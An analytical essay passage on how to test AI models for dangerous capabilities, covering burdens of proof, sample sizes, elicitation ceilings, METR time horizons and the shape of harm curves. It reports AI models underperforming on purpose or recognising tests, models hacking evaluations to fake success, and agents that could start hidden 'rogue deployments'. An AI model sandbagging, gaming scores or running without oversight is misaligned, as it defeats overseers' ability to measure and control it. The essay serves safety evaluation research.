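Anterola and colleagues' rule depends on a single success, even though they use a confidence limit to keep one noisy attempt from deciding the outcome. The lower limit is above zero whenever a model has succeeded at least once, whether in ten attempts, where the limit is 0.25 percent, or in a thousand. The interval therefore does not affect the decision.

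A rule that responds to any success can still be sensible. Anterola and colleagues chose it over a 5 percent threshold because no model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first completion marks a real change, and because a company can always dispute a particular percentage. But the result depends on how often the developer tries. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 95 percent chance in 59. A developer that wants to avoid triggering the safeguards therefore has an incentive to make few attempts, so the researchers have good reason to want the number fixed in advance. They also want the token budget fixed, because success rates rise with the budget and haven't yet leveled off.

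They also list the success rates of both Opus models as below 5 percent, which ten or fifteen failures can't establish. The number of steps each model completed is better evidence. Opus 4.5 completed 11 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22. Someone who counts only complete attacks ignores this partial progress, and so will demand more attempts than the evidence requires.

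### When one mistake costs more than the other

One ground for the rule-out view is that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let C be the cost of adding safeguards, and let L be the loss that they would prevent if the model is above the threshold. Adding them costs C for certain. Leaving them out costs L with probability P(above), the probability that the model is above the threshold. The developer should add them when

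P(above) > C / L.

If the safeguards cost $5 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, the developer should add them once it thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous. In the earlier example, where the developer's best guess was somewhat below the threshold, doubling the standard deviation raised that chance from 2 to 16 percent. That increase makes the safeguards worth adding, even though the developer still thinks the model is probably safe.

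The same formula can justify the rule-in view. If the safeguards cost $95 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, the developer should wait to use them until it is 95 percent sure that the model is dangerous. If they cost $5 million, it should use them unless it is 95 percent sure that the model is not dangerous. Some of the disagreement may come from picturing different safeguards. Righetti writes about locking down a model's weights and pausing development, which are expensive. Someone thinking of a cheaper safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code, should ask for much less evidence before switching it on.

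A legal burden of proof can leave out C, the cost of safeguards. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that requiring people to prove every risky step harmless would rule out every option, because inaction and strict regulation create risks too. This is a good objection to a burden of proof that ignores C, but not to the formula, which includes it.

The formula requires the probability that this model is dangerous, which the confidence limit from a statistical rule-out doesn't provide. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses prior odds to supply it. The developer starts with odds that the model is dangerous, multiplies them by the strength of the test evidence, and releases the model if the resulting odds are low enough given what is at stake.

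For a simple case, suppose that a dangerous model succeeds in exactly 5 percent of attempts and a safe one never does. Each failure then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95. To bring the probability of danger down to 5 percent, a developer needs this many failures in a row:

| Probability of danger before testing | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15 |
| 50% | 58 |
| 90% | 101 |

A regulator that demands 95 percent confidence from every developer in effect assumes that each model is about as likely to be dangerous as not before it is tested. The standard is therefore too strict for a small model that resembles many harmless ones and too lenient for a model that its own developer expects to be dangerous. But with a single standard, the regulator and the developer don't have to agree on how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing.

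### What a developer gains by not testing

The other reason for the rule-out view is about incentives, and it would matter even if the two mistakes were equally bad. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is above the threshold. Safeguards would cost $10 million, and a perfectly accurate test would cost $1 million.

| | Expected cost of skipping the test | Expected cost of running the test |
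|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only if the test shows danger | $0 | $1 million + 20% × $10 million = $3 million |
| Safeguards unless the test shows safety | $10 million | $3 million |

Under rule-in, the test can only cost the developer money, so a developer that cares only about its own costs won't run it. Under rule-out, the test saves the developer $7 million on average.

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (1997) found that the law on toxic chemicals can discourage manufacturers from studying whether their products are harmful. People who sue a manufacturer over a disease such as cancer have to produce research showing that the product caused it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research. If it does none, it will probably avoid liability, because hardly anyone else will do it. If it does the research and finds a risk, people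 who sue may be able to use the findings as evidence. Regulators can add to the incentive not to look, because a company that voluntarily reports a hazard may face demands for more tests or limits on sales.

Wagner cites figures that fit this account. In 1984, the US National Research Council found that enough was known to make at least a partial assessment of health hazards for 94 percent of pesticides, 92 percent of drugs and 95 percent of food additives, all of which faced testing requirements. For unregulated chemicals in commerce, the figure was about 10 percent. Some of the gap may reflect other differences between these groups, such as greater scientific interest in drugs than in solvents, but so large a gap is hard to explain without the testing rules.

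Legal scholars call one remedy a penalty default. Lawmakers choose a starting rule that a company will dislike, so that the company has a reason to produce the information that would exempt it. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, finds examples in US law, including California's Proposition 65. Businesses there must warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer, unless the business can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. A rule-out requirement for AI would work the same way, by requiring safeguards unless the developer can show that the dangerous capability is absent.

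None of this is a reason to raise the risk estimate for an untested model. In the example, the probability of danger is 20 percent under both rules.

A penalty default also has to let developers escape the penalty by testing. Wagner separates uncertainty that manufacturers could remove with a reasonable amount of testing from uncertainty that science can't yet resolve. A burden of proof produces information only about the first kind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests in general were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Where that is still true, testing can't lift the penalty, so the rule gives developers no reason to test. It only makes safeguards compulsory, and its supporters have to justify it on that basis.

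If developers can meet the requirement through testing, they have a new reason to test badly, since every task the model fails counts in their favor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to do this, such as putting little effort into elicitation, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, and not reporting key results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that without a duty to document dangers, developers also have an incentive to suppress records of them. A rule-out requirement therefore needs someone other than the developer to check how the tests were done.

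One such check is to run the test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If the test fails to draw the capability out of that model, the new model's failures are no evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests draw the capability out of them.

### The price of a rule-out

A model with a 5 percent success rate fails n independent attempts in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability first drops below 5 percent at n = 59, where it is 4.8 percent. A developer that sees 59 independent attempts all fail can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 5 percent.

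Nuclear engineers use the same number. To show that a reactor would survive an accident, they run a computer simulation of the accident 59 times, varying the uncertain inputs at random, and keep the worst result. Each run has a 5 percent chance of landing in the worst 5 percent of possible results, so the chance that none of the 59 does is again 4.8 percent. The engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that their worst run is at least as bad as 95 percent of possible results, and they call this the 95/95 rule.

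The method tends to overestimate. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a bell curve whose true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The highest of 59 runs averaged 2.313, about 41 percent too high. They recommended using the fourth-highest of 153 runs instead, which gives the same confidence and reduces the excess to 21 percent.

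The AI equivalent is to make more attempts and allow a few successes.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate passes | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 93% |

All three versions are equally likely to flag a model at the threshold, but the one with the fewest attempts also flags nearly half of the models whose success rate is only a fifth of the threshold. A developer that expects its model to be well below the threshold can make a false alarm less likely by running more attempts.

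A developer whose model fails the test can't simply repeat the 59 attempts until it gets a set with no successes, because a model with a 5 percent success rate has a 39 percent chance of producing at least one such set in ten tries. The nuclear rule has a related weakness. Pal and Makai (2004) warned in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that engineers who repeat the whole procedure will quite often get a higher limit than before. The worst result in a second set of 59 runs has an even chance of exceeding the worst in the first.

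Ruling out a lower rate takes more attempts. The number of clean attempts needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate to exclude, so a 1 percent rate takes 299 attempts and a 0.1 percent rate takes 2,995. Wagner quotes a calculation that a toxicologist would need three million animals, plus three million more for comparison, to exclude a cancer rate of one in a million, an experiment that nobody runs. Trials with people become expensive at much smaller sizes. At $50,000 per participant, the virus trial would cost about $3 million for 59 AI-assisted novices and $15 million for 299, before counting the comparison group.

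These counts also assume that the attempts are independent. Prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together. In one of Kaur's examples, with groups of 25 related prompts and a modest correlation within each group, the effective sample size is only about 29 percent of the number of prompts, so it would take about 200 prompts to provide as much evidence as 59 independent ones. Repeating the cyber test on a single practice network has the same problem, because it can rule out success on that network but reveals little about others.

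A better test can provide as much evidence in one attempt as a weaker test does in thousands. Kaur compares a standard list of prompts with a skilled team that adapts its approach to the model. In a made-up example, the team gets harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by that team provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 prompts without a harmful response, from a list meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent. If the team succeeded just as often against acceptable models as unsafe ones, its failure would provide no evidence. These figures concern harmful outputs, which depend partly on whether a model refuses, but the same reasoning applies to capability. Before running thousands of attempts, a developer should ask how differently a dangerous model and a safe one would do on each.

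### Caution on top of caution

The main criticism of the rule-out view predates modern AI. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) studied how US agencies estimated cancer risks. At each step where the science was unclear, the assessors chose the assumption that gave the higher risk. For example, they assumed that factories ran at full capacity and that the people most at risk spent their whole lives at the most polluted spot. Assumptions that each look prudent can multiply into a large overestimate. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor doubles each one, the estimate comes out 2⁵ = 32 times too high.

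An AI developer can do the same. Suppose it divides a cyberattack into five stages and tests each one separately. The model succeeds in five of ten attempts at each stage, so the best guess for the whole attack is 0.5⁵, or 3 percent. The upper end of the exact 95 percent range for each stage is 81 percent, and multiplying the five upper limits gives 35 percent. But if the errors in the five stages are independent, the chance that all five true rates are that high is roughly one in 100 million. A single 95 percent range for the whole attack would have an upper limit of around 10 percent. The developer might then add a safety margin. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such margins, which developers measure in months of progress or in computing power. After all these adjustments, nobody can tell how cautious the final figure is.

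Overstating some risks more than others is worse than overstating them all equally. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine that substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but that assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. Regulators will then restrict B and may drive people to use A. The less anyone knows about a substance, the more room there is to overstate its risk, so attention shifts from the largest hazards to the least understood ones. Likewise, a safety team that ranks models by the upper limits of their risk estimates would put a barely tested model with a 3 percent chance of being dangerous ahead of a well-tested one with a 10 percent chance.

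New products are at the greatest disadvantage, because their makers have to prove them safe while older products stay on sale until someone proves them harmful. If a new AI model is safer than the one it would replace, a strict rule-out requirement keeps the less safe model in use. Officials may not notice, because people blame them more for harm they allowed than for benefits they delayed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, find this bias in how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

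In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace-safety agency disputed the charge that risk experts are overcautious. Some assumptions also understate risk, as when an assessor leaves out a hazard that nobody has thought of. The 32-fold figure assumes that every error overstates the risk, and critics still have to show that this is true in a given case.

Nichols and Zeckhauser object most to the information the method leaves out. Senior officials at the Environmental Protection Agency usually saw only a "plausible upper bound", without the most likely figure or the range. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend reporting the range, the probability of each figure in it, and the expected value, and basing decisions on the expected value. If one set of assumptions gives a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and has a 90 percent chance of being right, and another gives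 1 in 10,000 with a 10 percent chance, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. That is nearly twice the most likely figure and a fifth of the cautious one. A society that cares a lot about avoiding cancer can then spend more to prevent each case, rather than inflate the estimated number of cases.

A supporter of rule-out can accept nearly all of this. The developer can publish its expected value next to the upper limit. It can also carry its actual uncertainty through every step and apply the margin once, at the end, where readers can see it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose doing this with Bayesian networks, which link the uncertain parts of an estimate and update them together as evidence arrives. The C/L formula already meets the demand for expected values, since it compares the cost of safeguards with the expected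 loss from leaving them out.

The two sides still differ over incentives. Someone who goes only by expected value would let a developer skip both the test and the safeguards if the developer's prior probability of the capability is low enough. Someone who worries that developers will avoid testing would require safeguards even then. There is no need to inflate the risk estimate to do this, because developers would test to avoid the cost of the safeguards, and that cost doesn't depend on the estimate they publish.

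## Which way capability tests err

Ruling out a capability requires an upper bound on what the model can do. When a model fails at 59 attacks in a row, the failures are good evidence of safety only if a more skilled person could not have got it to succeed. If tests usually understate what a model can do, a developer should raise its estimate of the model's capabilities as well as widen the error bars.

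A capability test can mislead in two ways. The score may be an inaccurate measure of how well the model can do the test's own task, usually making the model look weaker than it is. Success at that task may also be a poor guide to what the model could do in the world, which often makes the model look stronger than it is. Both errors can affect the same test.

### Why a score is a floor

If a model breaks into the practice network, and did not cheat, nobody can find out later that it was unable to. A failure is different, because another prompt or a better tool might have led to success. Write s(e) for the model's success rate under a setup e, meaning a particular combination of prompt, tools, time limit and extra training. Then

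capability = the highest s(e) among all setups a competent person could use

test result = the highest s(e) among the setups the tester tried.

A capability test can overstate what a system can do only through luck or scoring mistakes, because a competent person could use any setup the tester tried. Trying another setup can raise the best result but never lower it.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) concluded that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Their main example is a benchmark of software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of one common type. Another team then gave it better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work, and the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated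 attempts. Barnett and Thiergart argued that no principled method exists for telling when testers have drawn out all of a model's capabilities. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might also learn the missing skills from material in its prompt.

Barnett and Thiergart allowed one exception, for tests of whether people could misuse a model. Testers then only have to be better than the attackers at getting results from it, which is possible in principle. But they thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 didn't meet even this standard. They made no such exception for a model acting on its own, since it might make better use of its abilities than any tester could.

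A failed search for a dangerous capability is evidence that the model lacks it, though not grounds for certainty. Suppose a developer gives its model a 20 percent chance of having the capability, and its testers do not find it. If the testers would have found it 80 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 5 percent. If they would have found it only 30 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 15 percent. A developer that treats the weaker search as if it were the stronger one will set its estimate too low.

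METR has since published a limited upper bound on what AI agents could do. For its first report on risks inside AI companies, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the AI agents there could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it.

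METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, the companies' accounts of how they used the models, and public evidence of real-world performance. It also gave weight to the fact that nobody had seen the models do certain things. This evidence avoids part of Barnett and Thiergart's objection, because a company's staff try far more setups in a month of daily work than a test team can. The ceiling covered only one kind of action against one kind of defender, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

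### Building a ceiling

Upper-bound elicitation tries to make the tester's search at least as good as any realistic user's. In outline, it works like this:

1. *Name the most capable realistic user.* For a model that people can reach only through the company's servers, this might be a well-funded criminal group. For an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, it is someone able to retrain it. State agencies are harder to judge because their abilities are secret, although Barnett and Thiergart note that a skilled agency may have little need of a model no better than its own staff.
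2. *Give the model tools and computation.* It should have at least what that user could afford, including long attempts and repeated ones.
3. *Fine-tune it for the task.* The tester trains the model further on problems that resemble the dangerous one.
4. *Remove refusals.* The tester uses a version without safety training, or trains the refusals away, so that a low score reflects inability and not unwillingness.
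5. *Repeat until the gains flatten.* Each round keeps the best setup so far and tries to improve on it.
6. *Add a margin for later improvements.* Users will go on finding better methods after the test is over.

In the cyber test, the first setup might succeed in 20 percent of attempts. Better tools raise this to 38 percent, fine-tuning raises it to 47, and two more rounds raise it to 49 and then 50. The developer might then use 60 percent as its upper bound on the success rate.

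The fifth step is the weakest because gains also flatten when testers run out of ideas. If testers had made only small adjustments to the first setup for GPT-4 Turbo, its scores might have leveled off near 5 percent. Two teams that work separately and reach the same score give better evidence of a ceiling than one team whose progress has stopped. The third step is also limited, because testers can fine-tune a model only on problems for which somebody has examples. That excludes any kind of attack that no human has thought of.

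A company's testers can fine-tune a model and remove its refusals, which gives them an advantage over customers who can't alter it. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights, so whether the test results are a ceiling on what users can do with the model depends on the company's security. Testers of an open-weight model never have the advantage.

OpenAI faced that situation in 2025, when it was preparing to release its open-weight gpt-oss models. To study the worst case, its researchers tried to fine-tune gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on relevant tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking-competition puzzles in a coding environment. They then compared the fine-tuned versions with other developers' open-weight models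 and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" capability threshold in both fields.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3. It may have slightly advanced biological capability compared with the other open-weight models. OpenAI counted these results in favor of release.

The study measured the effect of a strong attacker's effort instead of guessing at it. But its ceiling for gpt-oss was relative to o3, so if OpenAI had misjudged o3, it would have misjudged gpt-oss too. The study also measured only what one expert team could achieve with the methods of 2025, while people can keep applying newer methods to the same weights for years. Any margin for later improvements therefore has to be larger for an open-weight model than for one the company can withdraw.

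### How much tests miss

Limiting computation is one of the best-measured ways that tests understate a model's capabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a 32-step attack on the simulated corporate network described earlier. When it raised the limit for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens, results improved by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. For a model that completes ten steps, a 59 percent gain means about six more. An attacker needs a larger budget to get this gain, but no extra skill. A score at 10 million tokens therefore understates what a patient user could achieve, and a score at 100 million does too, by an unknown amount.

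The institute first reported three complete attacks in ten attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and later revised the figure to six. With so few attempts, the increase could be due to chance rather than a sign that the first test missed half of the model's ability. If the true success rate were 45 percent both times, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The token result is better evidence of bias because it repeats the same comparison at different budgets.

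The network also gives the model one fixed way in, so that results are comparable, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Real attackers can choose between tricking an employee and exploiting a flaw in the software, and either is enough. Their formula for getting in is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each route works. If both are 30 percent, an attacker who can try both gets in 51 percent of the time. A test limited to one route would miss the difference.

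Outside testers also have less time than users will. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, used five tasks, and called its evaluation preliminary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, general benchmarks can also miss a change because two models with similar overall scores may differ in a narrow field that matters for risk. A model may also recognize that it is being tested or underperform on purpose, which would make tests understate its capabilities further.

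The right correction for these shortfalls depends on the test and the model. A developer that has already tested at 100 million tokens should not add the 59 percent again. Better scaffolding also helps less when a model already handles tools well. Barnett and Thiergart thought future models might need less scaffolding, although they called this prediction very uncertain.

### When the tasks run out

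METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half of the time. Near the top of the test, the error bars extend further above the estimate than below it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.3 times the lower end.

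The shape is lopsided because METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the collection, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the test. Its odds of success at that length are 4 to 1. If every doubling of task length halves the odds, they reach 1 to 1 after two doublings, which puts the horizon at 64 hours. If every doubling divides the odds by four, the horizon is 32 hours. The test provides almost no evidence about which rate is right. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

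Running the same tasks more times would not reduce the uncertainty much. METR runs each task six times. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model can do, and only new tasks can reduce it.

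Someone who thinks wide error bars should raise estimated risk could point to that long upper arm. Suppose a developer treats the interval as its belief about Opus 4.6's horizon, with half the probability on each side of 12 hours and each side shaped like half a bell curve in log-hours. The average is then about 19 hours, and the chance of a horizon over 24 hours is 21 percent. If the upper arm were as short as the lower one, that chance would be 5 percent.

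But the interval's high upper end may only reflect the missing tasks. For the previous model, Opus 4.5, the upper end was at first more than four times the central estimate. After METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, the upper end fell to 2.3 times the estimate, which stayed near five hours. The model was not much stronger than METR had first estimated. A developer that had acted on the top of the original range would have been too cautious, though it could not have known this beforehand.

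By November 2026 METR had a new collection with much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks extend the top of the scale, which reduces the error from having too few hard tasks. But most of their human completion times are estimates, which adds another source of error.

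That second error can be large. In November 2026 the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's earlier data (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*) and found that random uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14 percent. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. An estimated horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current rate of doubling, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress.

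Other choices push the figure in known directions:

| Feature of METR's method | Effect of correcting it on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| It averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who gave up | up by 28 to 47 percent |
| It fits a curve that is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks | down by up to 35 percent |
| It times contractors who don't know the project, and who are slower than regular staff | down, by an unknown amount |

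The first figure is from ErnestScribbler and the second is from METR. The alternative curves that lower the 50 percent horizon can also double the 80 percent horizon, so switching curves can make the same model look weaker or stronger depending on which horizon is used.

Even a correct time horizon needs interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A twofold error in the horizon is a small error in ability in the first range and a larger one in the second.

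METR's error bars give little reason to raise capability estimates in general. They do justify raising an estimate when the test has too few tasks that are hard for the model, but even then, the case of Opus 4.5 is a reason not to raise it all the way to the top of the interval.

### Errors that make a model look stronger

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data. If 30 of 100 questions have leaked, and a model answers all of those correctly but only 40 percent of the others, it scores 58 percent, although it would score 40 percent on new questions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking for leaked material before comparing models, and METR keeps about 85 percent of its time-horizon tasks private.

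Scoring can also be wrong. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on its longest tasks, the model had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. It now searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the ones it flags. Scoring errors can also make a model look less capable than it is, since a broken task can fail a model that solved it. A model that cheats may still be dangerous. If it gets the file in the cyber test by breaking into the scoring program, it has not completed the attack, but it has shown that it can break into a program.

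The largest overstatements of capability probably occur because test tasks differ from real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success that a computer can check. In METR's studies, agents did worse when the tasks were messier, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

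The November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. According to Faisal, METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use. They rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found a similar gap when it examined how the company's staff use coding agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. If a model completes nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, its 50 percent horizon for this work is about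 a tenth of a work week, or less.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap at 80 percent success. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

There are two reasons to be cautious about those ratios. Naam compared the companies' figures with estimates he derived from a composite index of benchmark scores, not with METR measurements of the same models. An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as assigned, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15 percent of an agent's tasks are impossible, it has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, so some of the gap may come from impossible tasks. But Udinmwen's figures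 are less affected by both problems, because they are direct results at close to 50 percent success, and they too show models doing much worse on real research than METR's chart would suggest.

How reassuring this is about dangerous capabilities depends on the danger. An employer needs a model that is right nearly every time, but a criminal may need only one success and can often check for it automatically, for example by testing whether a stolen password works. Even a model with a 5 percent success rate will usually succeed at least once in 59 attempts. METR's findings inside the companies fit this distinction. Where progress was easy to check, as in finding software vulnerabilities, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker where they needed strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of an adversary.

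The results from office work therefore give little reason to lower an estimate of how well a model finds software flaws, but more reason to lower an estimate of how well it can stay hidden for a month in a monitored network. Anterola and colleagues consider the UK institute's range the best public proxy for this kind of capability, but not a direct estimate of success in real crime.

### When to move the estimate

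The developer in the earlier example expected a capability of 6, with a standard deviation of 2 and a threshold of 10. Its accurate test, with an error of 1, gave a score of 8. If the developer then learns that tests like this one also have a systematic error, it adds the average error back to the score and adds the variance of the systematic error (here 1) to the variance of the random error. It then applies the same updating formula.

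| What the developer believes about the test | New best guess | P(above the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| No systematic error | 7.6 | 0.4% |
| Systematic error of unknown direction, averaging 0 | 7.3 | 1.0% |
| Understates capability by 2 on average | 8.7 | 12% |
| Overstates capability by 2 on average | 6.0 | 0.03% |

In the second row, the direction of the test's error affects the probability far more than its spread does. The added uncertainty alone raises the probability from 0.4 to 1.0 percent. Knowing that the test errs low raises the probability to 12 percent, and knowing that the test errs high lowers it to below 0.4 percent.

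A developer needs evidence about whether the kind of test it ran overstates or understates capabilities, since the fact that tests are imperfect doesn't justify a correction in either direction. Rerunning some tasks with ten times the computation is a good source, because it measures how much the original test understated the capabilities of the developer's own model. Finding that test questions leaked into the training data is equally good evidence for lowering the estimate.

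The developer also has to check that it has not already made the correction. If it set a low score threshold to allow for weak elicitation, raising the test score as well would correct for the same shortfall twice. In a comparison with an older model, the shortfall may cancel out if the testers worked equally hard on both, but it will not if the new model gains more from better tools or if the benchmark is saturated only for the new model.

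The starting belief can be biased too. In January 2026, before joining METR, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between roughly 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, and the work week that Faisal reports for November is at the top of her range. A developer whose starting belief comes from older trends should raise it before looking at any test if the trend has since sped up.

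Correcting a test score for elicitation can raise the estimate of what a model would achieve, while correcting it for realism can lower it. Suppose the model in the cyber test succeeds in 20 percent of attempts, and the developer has good evidence that better tools and more computation would double this to 40 percent. The developer also has evidence that security staff would stop three quarters of the attacks that succeed on an unmonitored network. Its best guess for a defended company is then 10 percent, half the test score, even though the test understated what the model could do. For a small firm with an unmonitored network, the best guess is 40 percent.

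## Whether harm rises faster than capability

After correcting its test scores, a developer still has to estimate how much harm to expect at each level of capability. By Jensen's inequality, uncertainty about capability raises expected harm where the curve of harm against capability gets steeper, and lowers it where the curve flattens. Nobody has measured the whole curve for any AI capability, but the way attacks work gives some idea of its shape.

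### Ten steps and ten tries

Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. If an AI model succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, the attack works in

0.8¹⁰ = 11 percent

of cases. Now suppose the developer is unsure how good the model is. It thinks the model succeeds either 65 percent of the time at every step or 95 percent of the time at every step, with equal odds. The average is still 80 percent, but the chance that the attack works becomes

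½ × 0.65¹⁰ + ½ × 0.95¹⁰ = 31 percent.

Uncertainty lowers the estimated risk when an attacker has several tries and needs only one success. A thief gets ten tries at stealing a file, and each try works 20 percent of the time. The thief gets the file unless all ten tries fail, so the chance of theft is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If the success rate for all ten tries is instead equally likely to be 5 or 35 percent, the chance of theft falls to 69 percent.

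Uncertainty raises the chance that all ten steps succeed from 11 to 31 percent, which helps an attacker who needs every step to work. It also raises the chance of ten failures in ten tries by the same amount, which hurts an attacker who needs only one success.

The second result also depends on the thief wanting only one file. If the thief instead tries once at each of ten companies, and each success does separate damage, the expected number of successes is two, whether the success rate is known to be 20 percent or is equally likely to be 5 or 35 percent. Uncertainty then has no effect on expected harm. Much of cybercrime is like this, because a gang that has extorted one company can move on to the next. Stealing a secret or releasing a disease that spreads by itself is more like stealing the single file, because the first success does most of the harm.

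### Doubt about one step or about all of them

The chance of a successful ten-step attack rose from 11 to 31 percent because the steps were all easy or all hard together. If each step's success rate is 65 or 95 percent independently of the others, the average stays at 11 percent, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The ten tries stay at 89 percent for the same reason. If the first five steps share one unknown rate and the last five share another, the answer is in between:

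[½ × (0.65⁵ + 0.95⁵)]² = 20 percent.

The source of the uncertainty therefore matters as much as its size. If a developer tests each step of an attack separately, the sampling errors are independent, so they widen the range for the whole attack without changing its expected success rate. But if the testers used poor tools or the model deliberately underperformed, every step is affected at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) predicts that once analysts represent weak elicitation explicitly, it will outweigh every other uncertain input to their calculations, because it makes all the estimates too low together.

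### An S-shaped curve

Real attackers usually need several steps and can also try more than once. If an attack has k steps, each with success rate p, and the attacker can make n attempts on one target, the chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ.

With ten steps and ten attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds at every step is 1 percent when p, the chance of success at each step, is 0.5. It is 25 percent at 0.7, 68 percent at 0.8 and 99 percent at 0.9. The curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat at first because almost every attempt fails at some step, then it climbs quickly and levels off because the chance can't exceed 100 percent.

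Setting the second derivative to zero shows that the curve stops steepening where pᵏ = (k − 1)/(kn − 1). In this example, that happens at p = 0.79, where a single attempt works one time in eleven. Uncertainty about p raises the estimated risk below that point and lowers it above.

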